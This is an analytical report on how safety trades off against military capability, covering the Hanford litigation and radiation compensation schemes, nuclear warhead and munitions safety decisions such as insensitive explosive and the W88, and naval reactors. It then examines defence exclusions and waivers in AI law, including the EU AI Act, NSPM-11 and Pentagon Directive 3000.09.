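The Ninth Circuit rejected the government contractor defence in *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008). Congress had passed the Price-Anderson Act decades before *Boyle*, and the court held that the Act's detailed scheme for liability and indemnity ruled out a judge-made immunity. The court also found that making plutonium was abnormally dangerous, so the neighbours did not have to prove that the companies had been careless. The companies' claim that they had kept emissions within federally authorised levels did not change this.

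The neighbours still had to prove that Hanford's iodine had caused their illnesses. The two sides chose twelve plaintiffs as test cases, and the trial judge dismissed six of them before trial. In 2005 a jury awarded $227,508 to Steve Stanton and $317,251 to Gloria Wise, both of whom had thyroid cancer. It rejected the claims of three people with underactive thyroids. It could not agree about the sixth remaining plaintiff, who lost before a second jury.

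The plaintiffs' main difficulty was the size of their radiation doses. Witnesses testified that population studies had established a link to thyroid disease only at 100 rads or more. None of the plaintiffs had received that much, and many had received less than 40. The average dose in the government's thyroid study was about 17 rads, so most of the other neighbours would probably have had a similar difficulty.

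The appeals court upheld both awards and found errors that had harmed three of the losing plaintiffs. People who were not yet ill could not recover the cost of medical monitoring. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Goetz's *Federal Contractor Liability*. The test trial was supposed to encourage a settlement, but eighteen years after the first complaint most of the claims were still unresolved.

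Companies that had helped run the Nevada bomb tests did much better, because Congress had passed a law that made the United States the defendant in their place. The government then relied on *Feres*, the discretionary-function exception and other immunities, and the courts dismissed the suits. As a result, a person with thyroid cancer could get a jury trial if the radioactive iodine came from Hanford, but not if it came from a Nevada test.

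### Compensation without a lawsuit

Judge Logan noted in *Allen* that Congress could still help the people whose claims the court had rejected. In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain areas downwind of the Nevada tests and later developed a listed disease. The act also covered uranium miners and test participants. Claimants had to prove where they had lived or worked and what illness they had, but not that fallout had caused it or that anyone had been negligent.

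Congress created a separate scheme for nuclear weapons workers in 2000. It pays $150,000 and medical costs to workers with certain illnesses, including cancers that radiation probably caused. For some groups of workers without good dose records, the government presumes that radiation caused their cancers if they worked at a listed site for long enough.

The Hanford verdicts were much larger than these payments, but only two of the twelve test plaintiffs won anything. Averaged over all twelve, the jury's awards come to about $45,000 each, slightly less than a fallout victim could then get by filing a claim form. Filing a claim was also much faster than suing, as the Hanford lawsuit had already lasted fifteen years.

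The fallout scheme was less secure than a court judgment because Congress could let it expire, and did so in June 2024. In July 2025 Congress revived it, raised the payment for people downwind to $100,000 and extended it to New Mexico, where the Army had tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. Congress also added people who had lived near nuclear waste from the weapons programme in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska, but Hanford's neighbours are still not eligible.

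## Safety features that reduced weapon performance

The trade-off between safety and combat effectiveness that Justice Scalia described in *Boyle* is well documented for nuclear warheads, conventional bombs and submarine reactors. No civilian regulator licenses these designs, so nobody needed an exemption to reject a safer version that performed worse. Officials in the armed forces and the nuclear weapons programme decided how much performance to give up for safety, sometimes under pressure from a president or Congress.

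### Insensitive high explosive

A nuclear warhead contains a plutonium pit surrounded by chemical explosive, which squeezes the pit to start the nuclear reaction. If a crash or fire sets off the explosive, it can scatter plutonium dust without causing a nuclear explosion. In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares. The explosive in two of the bombs detonated when they hit the ground, spreading plutonium over the village's farmland.

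Insensitive high explosive makes such accidents much less likely. Its main ingredient, TATB, stays stable above 260°C. The Navy tested TATB for ordinary warheads in 1955 and 1956 but rejected it. According to *Department of Energy and Department of Defense Insensitive High Explosives and Propellants*, a chapter in a history of the Navy's munitions safety programme, TATB was weaker than TNT, and workers had to press it and then machine it into shape.

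*Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) compares conventional and insensitive explosives. The conventional kind can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 to 1,300. The insensitive kind also takes more than four times as much shock pressure to set off. This matters because an explosion turns plutonium into particles small enough to inhale and could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, while a fire would contaminate about one.

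Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive. A designer who wants the energy of 20 pounds of conventional explosive needs about 30 pounds of the insensitive kind, which also takes up more room. An aircraft can carry a slightly heavier bomb without much trouble. The extra weight and bulk matter more on a missile with eight warheads, and more still in an artillery shell that has to fit a 155-millimetre barrel.

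The first weapons with insensitive explosive entered the stockpile in 1979. In 1983 the Energy and Defense departments agreed to use it in all new nuclear weapons unless design and operational requirements called for conventional explosive. By 1990 a quarter of the stockpile had it, but no artillery shells or submarine missiles did.

### Why the Navy kept conventional explosive

The Navy has two main submarine warheads, the W76 and the more powerful W88. Engineers developed the W76's original missile, the Trident I, before insensitive explosive was available. In 1983, the W88's designers could choose either conventional or insensitive explosive.

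They chose conventional explosive, mainly because the Navy wanted its new Trident II missile to fly as far as possible with eight W88s on board. According to Drell and colleagues, insensitive explosive would have forced the Navy to accept one of these losses:

- a modest cut in the yield of each warhead
- one warhead fewer on each missile
- perhaps 10% less range

Reducing a missile's range by 10%, from 4,000 to 3,600 nautical miles, shrinks the area of ocean from which a submarine can hit a given target by almost a fifth.

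Officials also thought the safety gain would be minor "to the point of insignificance", because submarine missiles are kept at sea or at isolated bases. These missiles do avoid the risk of a plane crash, but crews still have to load them in port. The warheads on a Trident II sit in a ring around the third-stage motor, which burns a propellant that can detonate. If the motor exploded in a loading accident, fragments could hit the warheads from the side and set off their explosive.

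A propellant that was very hard to detonate was available. Using it in the third stage would have reduced the missile's maximum range by 100 to 150 nautical miles, or less than 4%. The Navy chose the more energetic propellant as well as the more energetic explosive, so each choice made the other more dangerous.

At about the same time, the Air Force accepted insensitive explosive for the W87 warhead, ten of which went on each MX missile. A long-range missile could evidently carry the explosive and still be useful, although the MX did not have to fit inside a submarine.

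### What the Drell panel said

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the country's nuclear weapons. In their full report, which the committee published as *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), they urged the government to fit every nuclear bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft with insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits, which can hold molten plutonium through several hours of burning aircraft fuel. They saw no technical reason for delay.

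The panel was more cautious about missiles and asked for a national review of each type. It called the W88 a "tough choice" because production had stopped when Rocky Flats closed, and the Navy could have used the pause to redesign the missile. The panel said the government lacked the data to know whether the W88 was safe. It wanted to require officials to prove that a weapon was safe instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

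That May, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had said the W88 was safe "when properly and safely deployed" and met all current nuclear explosive safety standards (Los Angeles Times, 1990). This did not really contradict the panel. The government had no numerical standard for scattering plutonium, so a warhead could meet every numerical standard even if its chance of contaminating a port was unknown.

The panel also criticised the make-up of the two groups that reviewed each weapon's safety. The service that would use the weapon always chaired them, and most of their members usually reported to that service, which the panel thought gave those members a career conflict of interest. It proposed independent "red teams" to look for flaws in each design. These teams would be able to take unresolved disputes directly to the secretaries of defence and energy.

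It predicted that arms treaties would reduce the number of warheads on each missile, and that a safer Trident II with a lighter load could fly farther than the existing one. Treaties did reduce the number, and outside analysts estimate that a Trident now carries four or five warheads on average. The requirement that justified conventional explosive in 1983 has largely disappeared.

By then the change had become harder for other reasons. A new explosive requires a redesigned nuclear core, and one estimate in the early 1990s was that adding modern safety features to the Minuteman III and both Trident missiles would take 10 to 20 nuclear tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992 and no longer had a factory to make the cores. Accepting a shorter range in 1983 would have been much easier than replacing finished warheads a decade later.

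In 1995, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the weapons laboratories, concluded that the government had mostly resolved the panel's concerns, largely by retiring old weapons. Retiring them removed the danger without requiring anyone to accept less capable replacements.

### Decisions on current warheads

The Air Force is still choosing insensitive explosive. The new warhead for its land-based missiles, now called the W87-1, will have it. NNSA's *W78 Replacement Program Cost Estimates IHE* (2019) describes the change as the most significant available improvement in the warhead's safety and security, and says that it would make production more efficient and that the design still met the Air Force's military requirements. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is also using insensitive explosive as the main charge in the W80-4, the warhead for a new cruise missile.

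The Navy has kept conventional explosive in its warheads through two refurbishments. The NNSA left it in the W76 when it extended that warhead's life, and in 2021 it finished the first W88 whose old conventional explosive had been replaced with fresh conventional explosive. The Navy will have another opportunity to change explosives with its next warhead, the W93.

### One-point safety

A full nuclear explosion requires the chemical explosive to go off in a carefully timed pattern that squeezes the pit evenly. A bullet or a fall would probably set it off at a single point, squeezing the pit unevenly. A warhead is "one-point safe" if such a detonation produces almost no nuclear yield.

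The Pentagon set the numerical standard in 1968. If the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The warhead's nuclear design must provide this protection without a separate safing device.

The Navy had learned from the W47, an early submarine warhead, that a separate safety device could make a weapon much less reliable. A wire inside the warhead's pit prevented a nuclear explosion until a motor pulled the wire out. In the 1960s, when the warheads were already at sea, engineers found that ageing wires could break and jam, so many of the warheads might not have worked. The laboratory had to rebuild them.

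The 1968 standards also capped the chance that a faulty circuit would arm a warhead at one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident. To meet the second limit, engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, put two "strong links" in the arming circuit. Each is a switch that closes only on a particular signal, such as an operator's code or the motion of flight. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an accident, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. A "weak link" is designed to fail before the strong links in a fire and disable the weapon.

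Drell and colleagues called this system relatively simple and inexpensive, and it reduces a weapon's performance only slightly. Yet only about half the stockpile had it in 1990, thirteen years after its introduction. An earlier review found that engineers had identified safety improvements for the stockpile in 1973 but that nobody began modifying weapons until 1984. The stockpile programme had given priority to building new weapons.

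These delays show that the armed forces could neglect a safety feature even when it barely reduced performance. Officials had worried since 1974 about a short-range missile, the SRAM-A, that bombers carried while waiting on alert. If a bomber caught fire, the missile might scatter plutonium or even produce a nuclear explosion. Cheney took the missile off those bombers in June 1990, after the problem became public.

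Officials acted faster on nuclear artillery shells. They found a safety problem in one type, the W79, in early 1988, and the panel praised how quickly they modified shells. No American nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* called this record perfect. The record is reassuring, but a few decades is too short a period to confirm a one-in-a-million standard.

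### Locks against unauthorised use

By 1960 the United States had placed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft. Visiting members of Congress were alarmed to find a lone American sentry guarding armed allied planes. Engineers proposed a lock inside the weapon that would keep it from arming until someone entered a code.

A lock can make a weapon useless if the code arrives late or an attack kills the people who have the code, though it does not reduce the weapon's yield or range. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they thought the weapons in Europe were safe enough for their purpose.

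President John F. Kennedy could overcome this resistance by withholding the additional weapons that the services and allies wanted in Europe. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped the deliveries until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces. In the order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), he also requested extra money in the Atomic Energy Commission's budget, so the services did not have to give up other equipment to pay for development.

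The memorandum attached to Kennedy's order, *NSAM 160*, shows that his advisers were worried about more than allies. A lock could serve three aims, each technically harder than the one before: stopping a single psychotic individual, meeting the legal requirement of American control, or preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

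The developers also changed the name. "Prescribed action link" became "permissive action link", which sounded less restrictive to officers.

Kennedy's order did not cover weapons outside NATO commands, and resistance to locks lasted longer there. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force set the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that crews would always have it, which would have made the lock useless. The Air Force has denied Blair's claim.

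The Navy resisted outside launch controls longest, for the serious reason that a submarine may be out of contact when war begins. The panel found in 1990 that submarine crews were not allowed to launch their missiles without an outside order but were physically able to. Later in the 1990s, the Navy reportedly changed the system so that crews needed a code from outside to launch.

### The Forrestal fire and insensitive munitions

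The Navy also had to decide whether to make conventional bombs safer, after an accident had already killed its own sailors. On 29 July 1967, a plane's rocket fired accidentally on the deck of the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, off Vietnam, and hit another plane's fuel tank. Burning fuel spread under planes loaded with bombs. The first bomb exploded within about two minutes, killing many of the men fighting the fire. In all, 134 people died and 161 were injured.

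The Forrestal was one of four American carriers that suffered such disasters between 1966 and 1981. *How Safe Should Our Weapons Be?* (Hayles, 2005), an Air War College paper, puts the combined toll at 219 dead and 709 injured. The Navy estimated that less sensitive munitions would have saved 148 of those lives.

In May 1984, nearly 17 years after the Forrestal fire, the head of the Navy, Admiral James Watkins, ordered that all Navy munitions be designed to resist accidents. An "insensitive munition" still works as intended but reacts less violently to a fire, bullet or nearby explosion. In one test, engineers hold the weapon in burning fuel for at least 30 minutes, and it passes if it does no more than burn. In another, they shoot it with heavy machine-gun bullets.

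The Navy's weapon offices objected. In October 1985, a team that included several of these offices argued that the Navy was more likely to lose a ship or a Marine battalion because it lacked the right weapons than because of a "fractional difference in sensitivity". *Joint service Insensitive Munition policy*, a chapter by someone who worked on the safety programme, quotes the team's paper and reports that officials told some contractors to ignore Watkins's order.

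The safety office tried to persuade the weapon offices with a demonstration, but they were not interested. In the demonstration, the safety office hung a weapon filled with insensitive explosive under the wing of an attack aircraft and hit the weapon with a 23-millimetre shell. The weapon burned and damaged the aircraft, but a pilot would have had time to eject. When engineers repeated the test with an ordinary explosive, the weapon destroyed the aircraft.

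Critics of the safer explosives had a reasonable argument about performance. In 1991 the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the Navy, warned that weaker explosives could require more bombs and flights to destroy the same targets. *U.S. Navy Strike Warfare Office questions the Insensitive Munition policy* reports that the Center also found that PBXN-109, one of the two safer fillings it studied, met the Navy's needs but was expensive. The objection to that filling was therefore the cost of compliance. The chapter responds that the explosive costs a few hundred dollars in a weapon worth hundreds of thousands. That answer is good for guided missiles but weaker for plain bombs, which cost far less.

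### The legal duty and its waivers

The Navy created a formal waiver process in May 1986. *Revision of the Navy Insensitive Munition policy* lists three acceptable grounds: lack of technology, prohibitive cost and urgent operational need. A board of Navy officials decided each case, and the Navy had to review every waiver annually. The Navy still aimed to convert all its munitions by 1995.

In 2001 Congress turned the policy into law for all the services. The U.S. Code requires the defence secretary to ensure, "to the extent practicable", that insensitive munitions are safe when something unplanned happens to them. The wording literally covers only munitions that are already insensitive, but the lawmakers' explanation makes clear that they meant munitions in general.

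A programme whose weapon failed the tests needed a waiver from the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers from the armed forces. By 2005 only one major Air Force or Navy weapon, the JASSM air-launched cruise missile, had passed every test, and it did so inside its storage container. Hayles describes a backlog of waivers, which the Pentagon tried to reduce in 2004 by letting each service cover many weapons in one request.

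The original Senate bill would have required the Pentagon to report its waivers to Congress with every annual budget. The final law required these reports only with the budgets for fiscal years 2003 to 2005, according to Wifcon's *Requirements Regarding Insensitive Munitions*.

Other figures give a rough idea of progress. Di Stasio's *Joint Enhanced Munitions Technology Program Changes and Insensitive Munitions* (2019) reported that 33 munitions had become compliant since about 2009 and 111 had improved without necessarily passing. *United States*, from the munitions industry group IMEMG, is more favourable, stating that most American munitions comply with the NATO standard. But it counts munitions with approved exceptions as compliant, even though they can fail a test.

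The JASSM is good evidence that safety does not have to make a weapon weaker. Its filling produces more blast than the Air Force's older explosive and is harder to set off. The safety features added less than 5% to the development cost, not counting earlier laboratory research. Converting an old weapon costs more, because engineers have to change a finished design and test it again.

Safer munitions can also preserve military capability. Hayles imagined 42 aircraft parked close together at an overseas base. One major accident could destroy or damage all of them with ordinary munitions, but no more than four with insensitive munitions. A similar accident had already happened in July 1991, when a fire in an ammunition vehicle spread through the Army base at Camp Doha, Kuwait, and destroyed more American tanks than the war with Iraq had.

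### The return to performance

In March 2019 the Pentagon's research office declared an "urgent need" for new capabilities and left the safety requirements for particular weapons to the services that bought them. The joint insensitive munitions programme became an "enhanced" munitions programme. Di Stasio, its manager, told a conference that safety remained important but improving performance was "paramount".

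Critics thought the earlier emphasis on safety had left American weapons behind China's. Navy scientists developed a powerful explosive called CL-20 in 1987, but the United States has used it only in limited applications. A 2021 study by the Energetics Technology Center, cited in Defense Daily, found that CL-20 penetrates 40% deeper than explosives based on HMX, a standard American ingredient. The study also said that China was using CL-20 in its weapons. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2024) blamed the shift after the Cold War towards safety, lower cost and lower risk, along with a lack of funding.

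The performance gap may be real, but safety policy is only one possible cause. The Soviet Union had collapsed, no service had issued a requirement for CL-20, and nobody had funded its development. These conditions would have held CL-20 back even if the Navy had never had a carrier fire.

### Naval reactors

The Navy was much stricter about its reactors. Its ships' reactors need no licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although its reactor programme has submitted new designs to the commission for advice. A single office, Naval Reactors, designs the plants, trains the crews, writes the rules and inspects the ships. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same formal arrangement for its waste, where it worked badly.

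Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the office for more than three decades, until 1982. He interviewed officers personally before letting them into the programme, insisted on written procedures, and sent examiners to test crews at sea. An officer who failed to meet his standards could lose his career.

Safety features sometimes reduced a submarine's speed or usable space. Heavy shielding protects the crew from radiation but adds weight that could have gone to engines or weapons. Rickover gave up on a reactor cooled by liquid sodium after leaks aboard the submarine Seawolf, and returned to pressurised water. The Soviet navy put compact reactors cooled by liquid metal in its Alfa-class submarines, which could exceed 40 knots, faster than any American submarine of the time. But the coolant could freeze if the reactor got too cold, and the Soviets built only a handful of these submarines.

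The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Most of the evidence comes from the Navy, but a serious accident in a foreign port would have been hard to hide. Still, in 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine Houston had leaked traces of radioactivity for about two years, including on visits to Japan. In 2014 it expelled dozens of sailors for cheating on exams at a reactor training site.

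Strict reactor rules may also have contributed to the loss of the submarine Thresher, which sank in 1963 with 129 men aboard. One common explanation is that its reactor shut down during an emergency and that the restart procedure, which was meant to protect the reactor, was too slow to restore power in time. Rickover's office shortened the procedure afterwards.

People usually give three reasons for the programme's strictness. First, a single director is accountable for it. Since 1982 the director has held posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department and served an eight-year term, long enough to answer for his own decisions. Second, crews live within yards of the reactor. Third, American warships need to visit foreign ports, whose governments could turn them away after an accident. New Zealand has banned nuclear-powered ships since the 1980s.

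The second reason can't explain much by itself, because Soviet crews also lived beside their reactors. A coolant failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight men within weeks, and a refuelling explosion near Vladivostok in 1985 killed ten. The Soviet navy needed foreign ports much less and had no equivalent of Rickover, which fits the other two explanations. But its shipyards were also under more pressure to hurry and had poorer quality control.

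### Who accepted a capability penalty

| Case | Penalty | Who would be harmed | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive explosive in air-carried nuclear weapons | More weight and bulk | Aircrews, people near bases and crash sites | Defence and energy officials, with pressure from Congress | Introduced from 1979 |
| Insensitive explosive in the W88 | About 10% of range, one warhead in eight, or some yield | Crews and people near submarine bases | Defence and energy officials, following Navy requirements | Rejected in 1983 |
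| One-point safety | Limits on warhead design | Anyone near an accident | Pentagon and Atomic Energy Commission | Strict standard from 1968, but slow replacement of old weapons |
| Locks on weapons in Europe | Possible delay or missing code | Potentially millions of people | President | Ordered in 1962 |
| Insensitive munitions | Sometimes less explosive power | Mostly service members | Service chiefs and weapon offices | Gradual change, with many waivers |
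| Naval reactors | More weight, less speed | Crews and people near ports | Director of Naval Reactors | Strict rules, with no reported reactor accident |

The size of the performance penalty does not explain these outcomes very well, because Rickover accepted heavier submarines while others took years to install cheap electrical safety devices. Danger to a service's own people does not explain them either, because the Navy's weapon offices resisted safer bombs after more than 200 sailors had died.

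Who had the power to insist on safety features seems to matter more. Kennedy could withhold weapons until the services accepted locks, and Rickover could keep an officer away from a reactor. Watkins ran the whole Navy, but he relied on weapon offices with other goals, and within two years the Navy had let them request waivers. The W88's designers worked under a policy that already allowed an exception for military requirements, which the Navy wrote.

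## Defence exclusions and waivers in AI law and policy

No civilian law governed the choice of explosive for the W88 warhead, so its designers needed no exemption to choose the more dangerous one. Military AI is in a similar position. European lawmakers excluded defence from their AI rules before those rules applied to anyone. In the United States, presidents and the Pentagon wrote the main rules on military AI and can change them without congressional approval.

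### The exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and requires the makers of riskier systems to meet standards for qualities such as accuracy, robustness and security. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any person or organisation, so it covers a company that builds targeting software for an army as well as the army itself. Neither has to apply for the exemption or justify it to a regulator.

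Much depends on the word "exclusively", because many AI systems, such as software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs, have both civilian and military buyers. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, an introductory note that helps courts interpret the law, deals with these mixed cases.

- If it sells the software only to an army, the Act does not apply.
- If it sells to an army and to the police, the company must comply with the Act, although the army can still use the software for military purposes.
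- If it sells only to traffic planners and an army then adapts a copy, the army's use is exempt. The company must still comply for the planners.
- If an army lends its own software to a flood-rescue service, whoever uses it for rescue work must make sure that it complies.

European legislators gave two reasons for the exclusion. For defence, they considered international law a more suitable way to regulate lethal force. For national security, the EU's treaties leave responsibility to the member states. The first reason is a good one for excluding weapons, but the exclusion also covers administrative software, such as a system for scheduling soldiers' dental appointments, where the reason is poor because the law of war does not cover such software. The heating plants at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, raised the same problem in the 1970s.

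The exclusion may matter less than its wording suggests. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that security agencies often lack the money and skill to build AI without industry, and that useful systems tend to start as commercial products. A company that sells to both civilian and defence buyers has to make its product comply or build a separate defence version, which may not be profitable. A defence ministry that buys an ordinary commercial model will therefore often get one that meets the Act's standards, even though the ministry could legally use one that doesn't.

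### The conflict with earlier case law

Vogiatzoglou also argues that the exclusion conflicts with a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *La Quadrature du Net*. The court held that the national-security exception covers only what governments do themselves. When a state requires private companies to act in a field that EU law governs, such as by keeping records of their customers' calls, EU law applies and judges can review the measure. Article 2(3), however, exempts private firms too. The court's reading of the EU's treaties outranks ordinary legislation, so a future judgment could narrow the exclusion.

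The argument is plausible but not conclusive. In 2020 the court was deciding whether member states could exempt themselves from an existing EU privacy rule. In the AI Act, the EU's own legislators set the law's scope, and a legislature can usually choose to regulate less than its powers allow.

The ruling is a bigger problem for governments that apply the exclusion too broadly. Civil-society groups fear that some will call border control or ordinary policing "national security" so they can use AI that the Act would otherwise restrict. The court distinguished threats to national security, which are serious and specific, from the general and permanent risk of disorder. That distinction may help a judge reviewing a particular emergency afterwards, but it is much less useful to a developer, who has to decide whether to comply before knowing what threat the buyer will face.

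An exempt system may be subject to other laws, as the Navy's sonar was. According to Verfassungsblog, EU data protection law still applies if security software relies on personal data that a private company collected.

### The Council of Europe's treaty and California's law

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, completed its own treaty on AI in 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, but they must still respect international law, including human rights.

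Vogiatzoglou finds the security exception in the Council of Europe's AI convention hard to justify, because the organisation's main treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, has no such exclusion. People harmed by a security agency's use of an AI system can still bring a case under the older treaty, but only after the harm has happened, whereas an AI safety rule is supposed to prevent it.

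California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the developers of the largest models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, much as a definition in the Noise Control Act excludes combat equipment. A developer that sells to the Pentagon must still follow the law, but it need not plan for harm that the armed forces cause by using its model lawfully.

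### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

The most general AI rules for American national-security agencies are presidential memoranda. President Joe Biden signed the first, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), in October 2024. He ordered a framework for governing AI and managing its risks, as described in ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Security Memorandum on AI*, and also asked for simpler purchasing. The framework prohibited a few uses, such as removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. It let an agency's chief AI officer waive other safeguards for a particular system if those safeguards would seriously impede the agency's work.

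On 5 June 2026, after a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on use, President Donald Trump replaced the Biden memorandum with his own, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). In it, he blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He also told them to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".

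Trump also required that every AI system the agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines a steerable system as one whose internal behaviour people can shape towards chosen objectives, and a controllable system as one that people can monitor and correct. He told agencies to test systems rigorously and to prioritise research on all four properties.

These two sets of orders conflict less than they seem to, because a military has its own reasons to want control. A drone that ignores its operator is dangerous to bystanders and useless to an army. The orders are harder to reconcile when making a system safer also makes it less effective, for example because it stops to ask for confirmation and loses the target. The memorandum has no rule for that case. It also doesn't define an unnecessary barrier, so officials who want to drop a test can argue that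 the test is one.

The concern with control is partly about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can switch off or degrade a system that troops depend on, or modify it substantially without the government's approval. That makes sense for a weapon in combat, but it also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous fault in a deployed model cannot fix or withdraw it without the government's agreement.

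Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, was harsher, complaining in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

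Trump ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems and asked that it stay as close as possible to the rules for civilian agencies, "to the extent appropriate". Officials are meant to start from the civilian rules and depart from them only where they have a reason, which is better than a blanket exclusion. But he cancelled NSM-25 and its associated guidance immediately and allowed 90 days to write the replacement. In the meantime, agencies had to rely mainly on their own internal policies.

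### What the memorandum ordered, and by when

Counting from 5 June, the 90-day deadlines fell on 3 September 2026 and the 120-day deadlines on 3 October.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Main officials responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defense Secretary |
| 3 September | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, White House budget director |
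| 3 September | Classified annex on sensitive issues | Not stated |
| 3 September | Plan for computing power and an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget director |
| 3 October | Faster purchasing of the newest models | Defense Secretary, intelligence chiefs |
| 3 October | Partnerships with companies to protect their models | Defense and Energy secretaries, intelligence chiefs |
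| 3 October | Shared data and models for common missions | Defense and Energy secretaries, intelligence chiefs |
| 3 October | Reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the federal personnel office |
| 3 October | Training curriculum | Defense Secretary, Director of National Intelligence |
| 3 October | Joint strategy for managing AI risks | Defense Secretary, intelligence chiefs |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | Defense Secretary, Director of National Intelligence |

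Faster purchasing and standard testing methods had the same deadline. An agency that met the purchasing deadline early could therefore have bought models before the government had agreed how to test them.

Outsiders will struggle to tell whether agencies met most of these deadlines, because the annex is secret and the White House reviews the risk strategy and testing methods before publication. The first task should be the easiest to check, because the Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons.

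### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised text, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

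Most autonomous weapons need approval at two stages. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. The group must approve it again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or environment restarts the process.

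At the first stage, the officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or get instructions from the operator. At the second stage, they check that tests have confirmed the weapon's performance in realistic conditions, that someone will monitor it in service, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it operates in unintended ways.

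The directive is self-regulation, and it contains three of the types of exception that Congress wrote into environmental law. One is an exclusion for autonomous cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles.

The senior review also has standing exemptions for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, and some non-lethal devices. The defensive exemption is sensible, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to react and a supervisor can still stop the weapon.

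The exemption for operator-selected targets depends on whether the operator chooses specific targets or only a type of target. A homing missile that an operator sends after a particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous and exempt from the review, but an otherwise identical missile sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous and needs the review. Project managers must record why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, but they don't need the three officials to agree.

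The third route is a waiver. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The deputy secretary cannot use this clause to cancel the requirements for testing and human judgment, but a weapon whose reviews were waived could enter service without the three officials having confirmed that it met either one.

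NSPM-11's waiver for keeping an uncooperative supplier is stricter, on paper, than the waiver for skipping the review of an autonomous weapon. Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, interprets this to include companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. An agency may keep such a company on if national security requires it, but for no more than a year at a time. The head of the agency must personally report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

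The directive requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. This trade-off between safety and performance is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires has no value. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, whereas the Pentagon gave designers of nuclear warheads a specific figure of one in a million.

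Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a review process, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Campaigners generally want "meaningful human control", a stronger standard than "appropriate" judgment.

### The update due in September 2026

No new version of the directive was publicly known by 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline. The 2023 text was probably still in force, though the Pentagon may have changed it without an announcement, as it did with its targeting doctrine that spring. Either way, the public does not know what an update would change.

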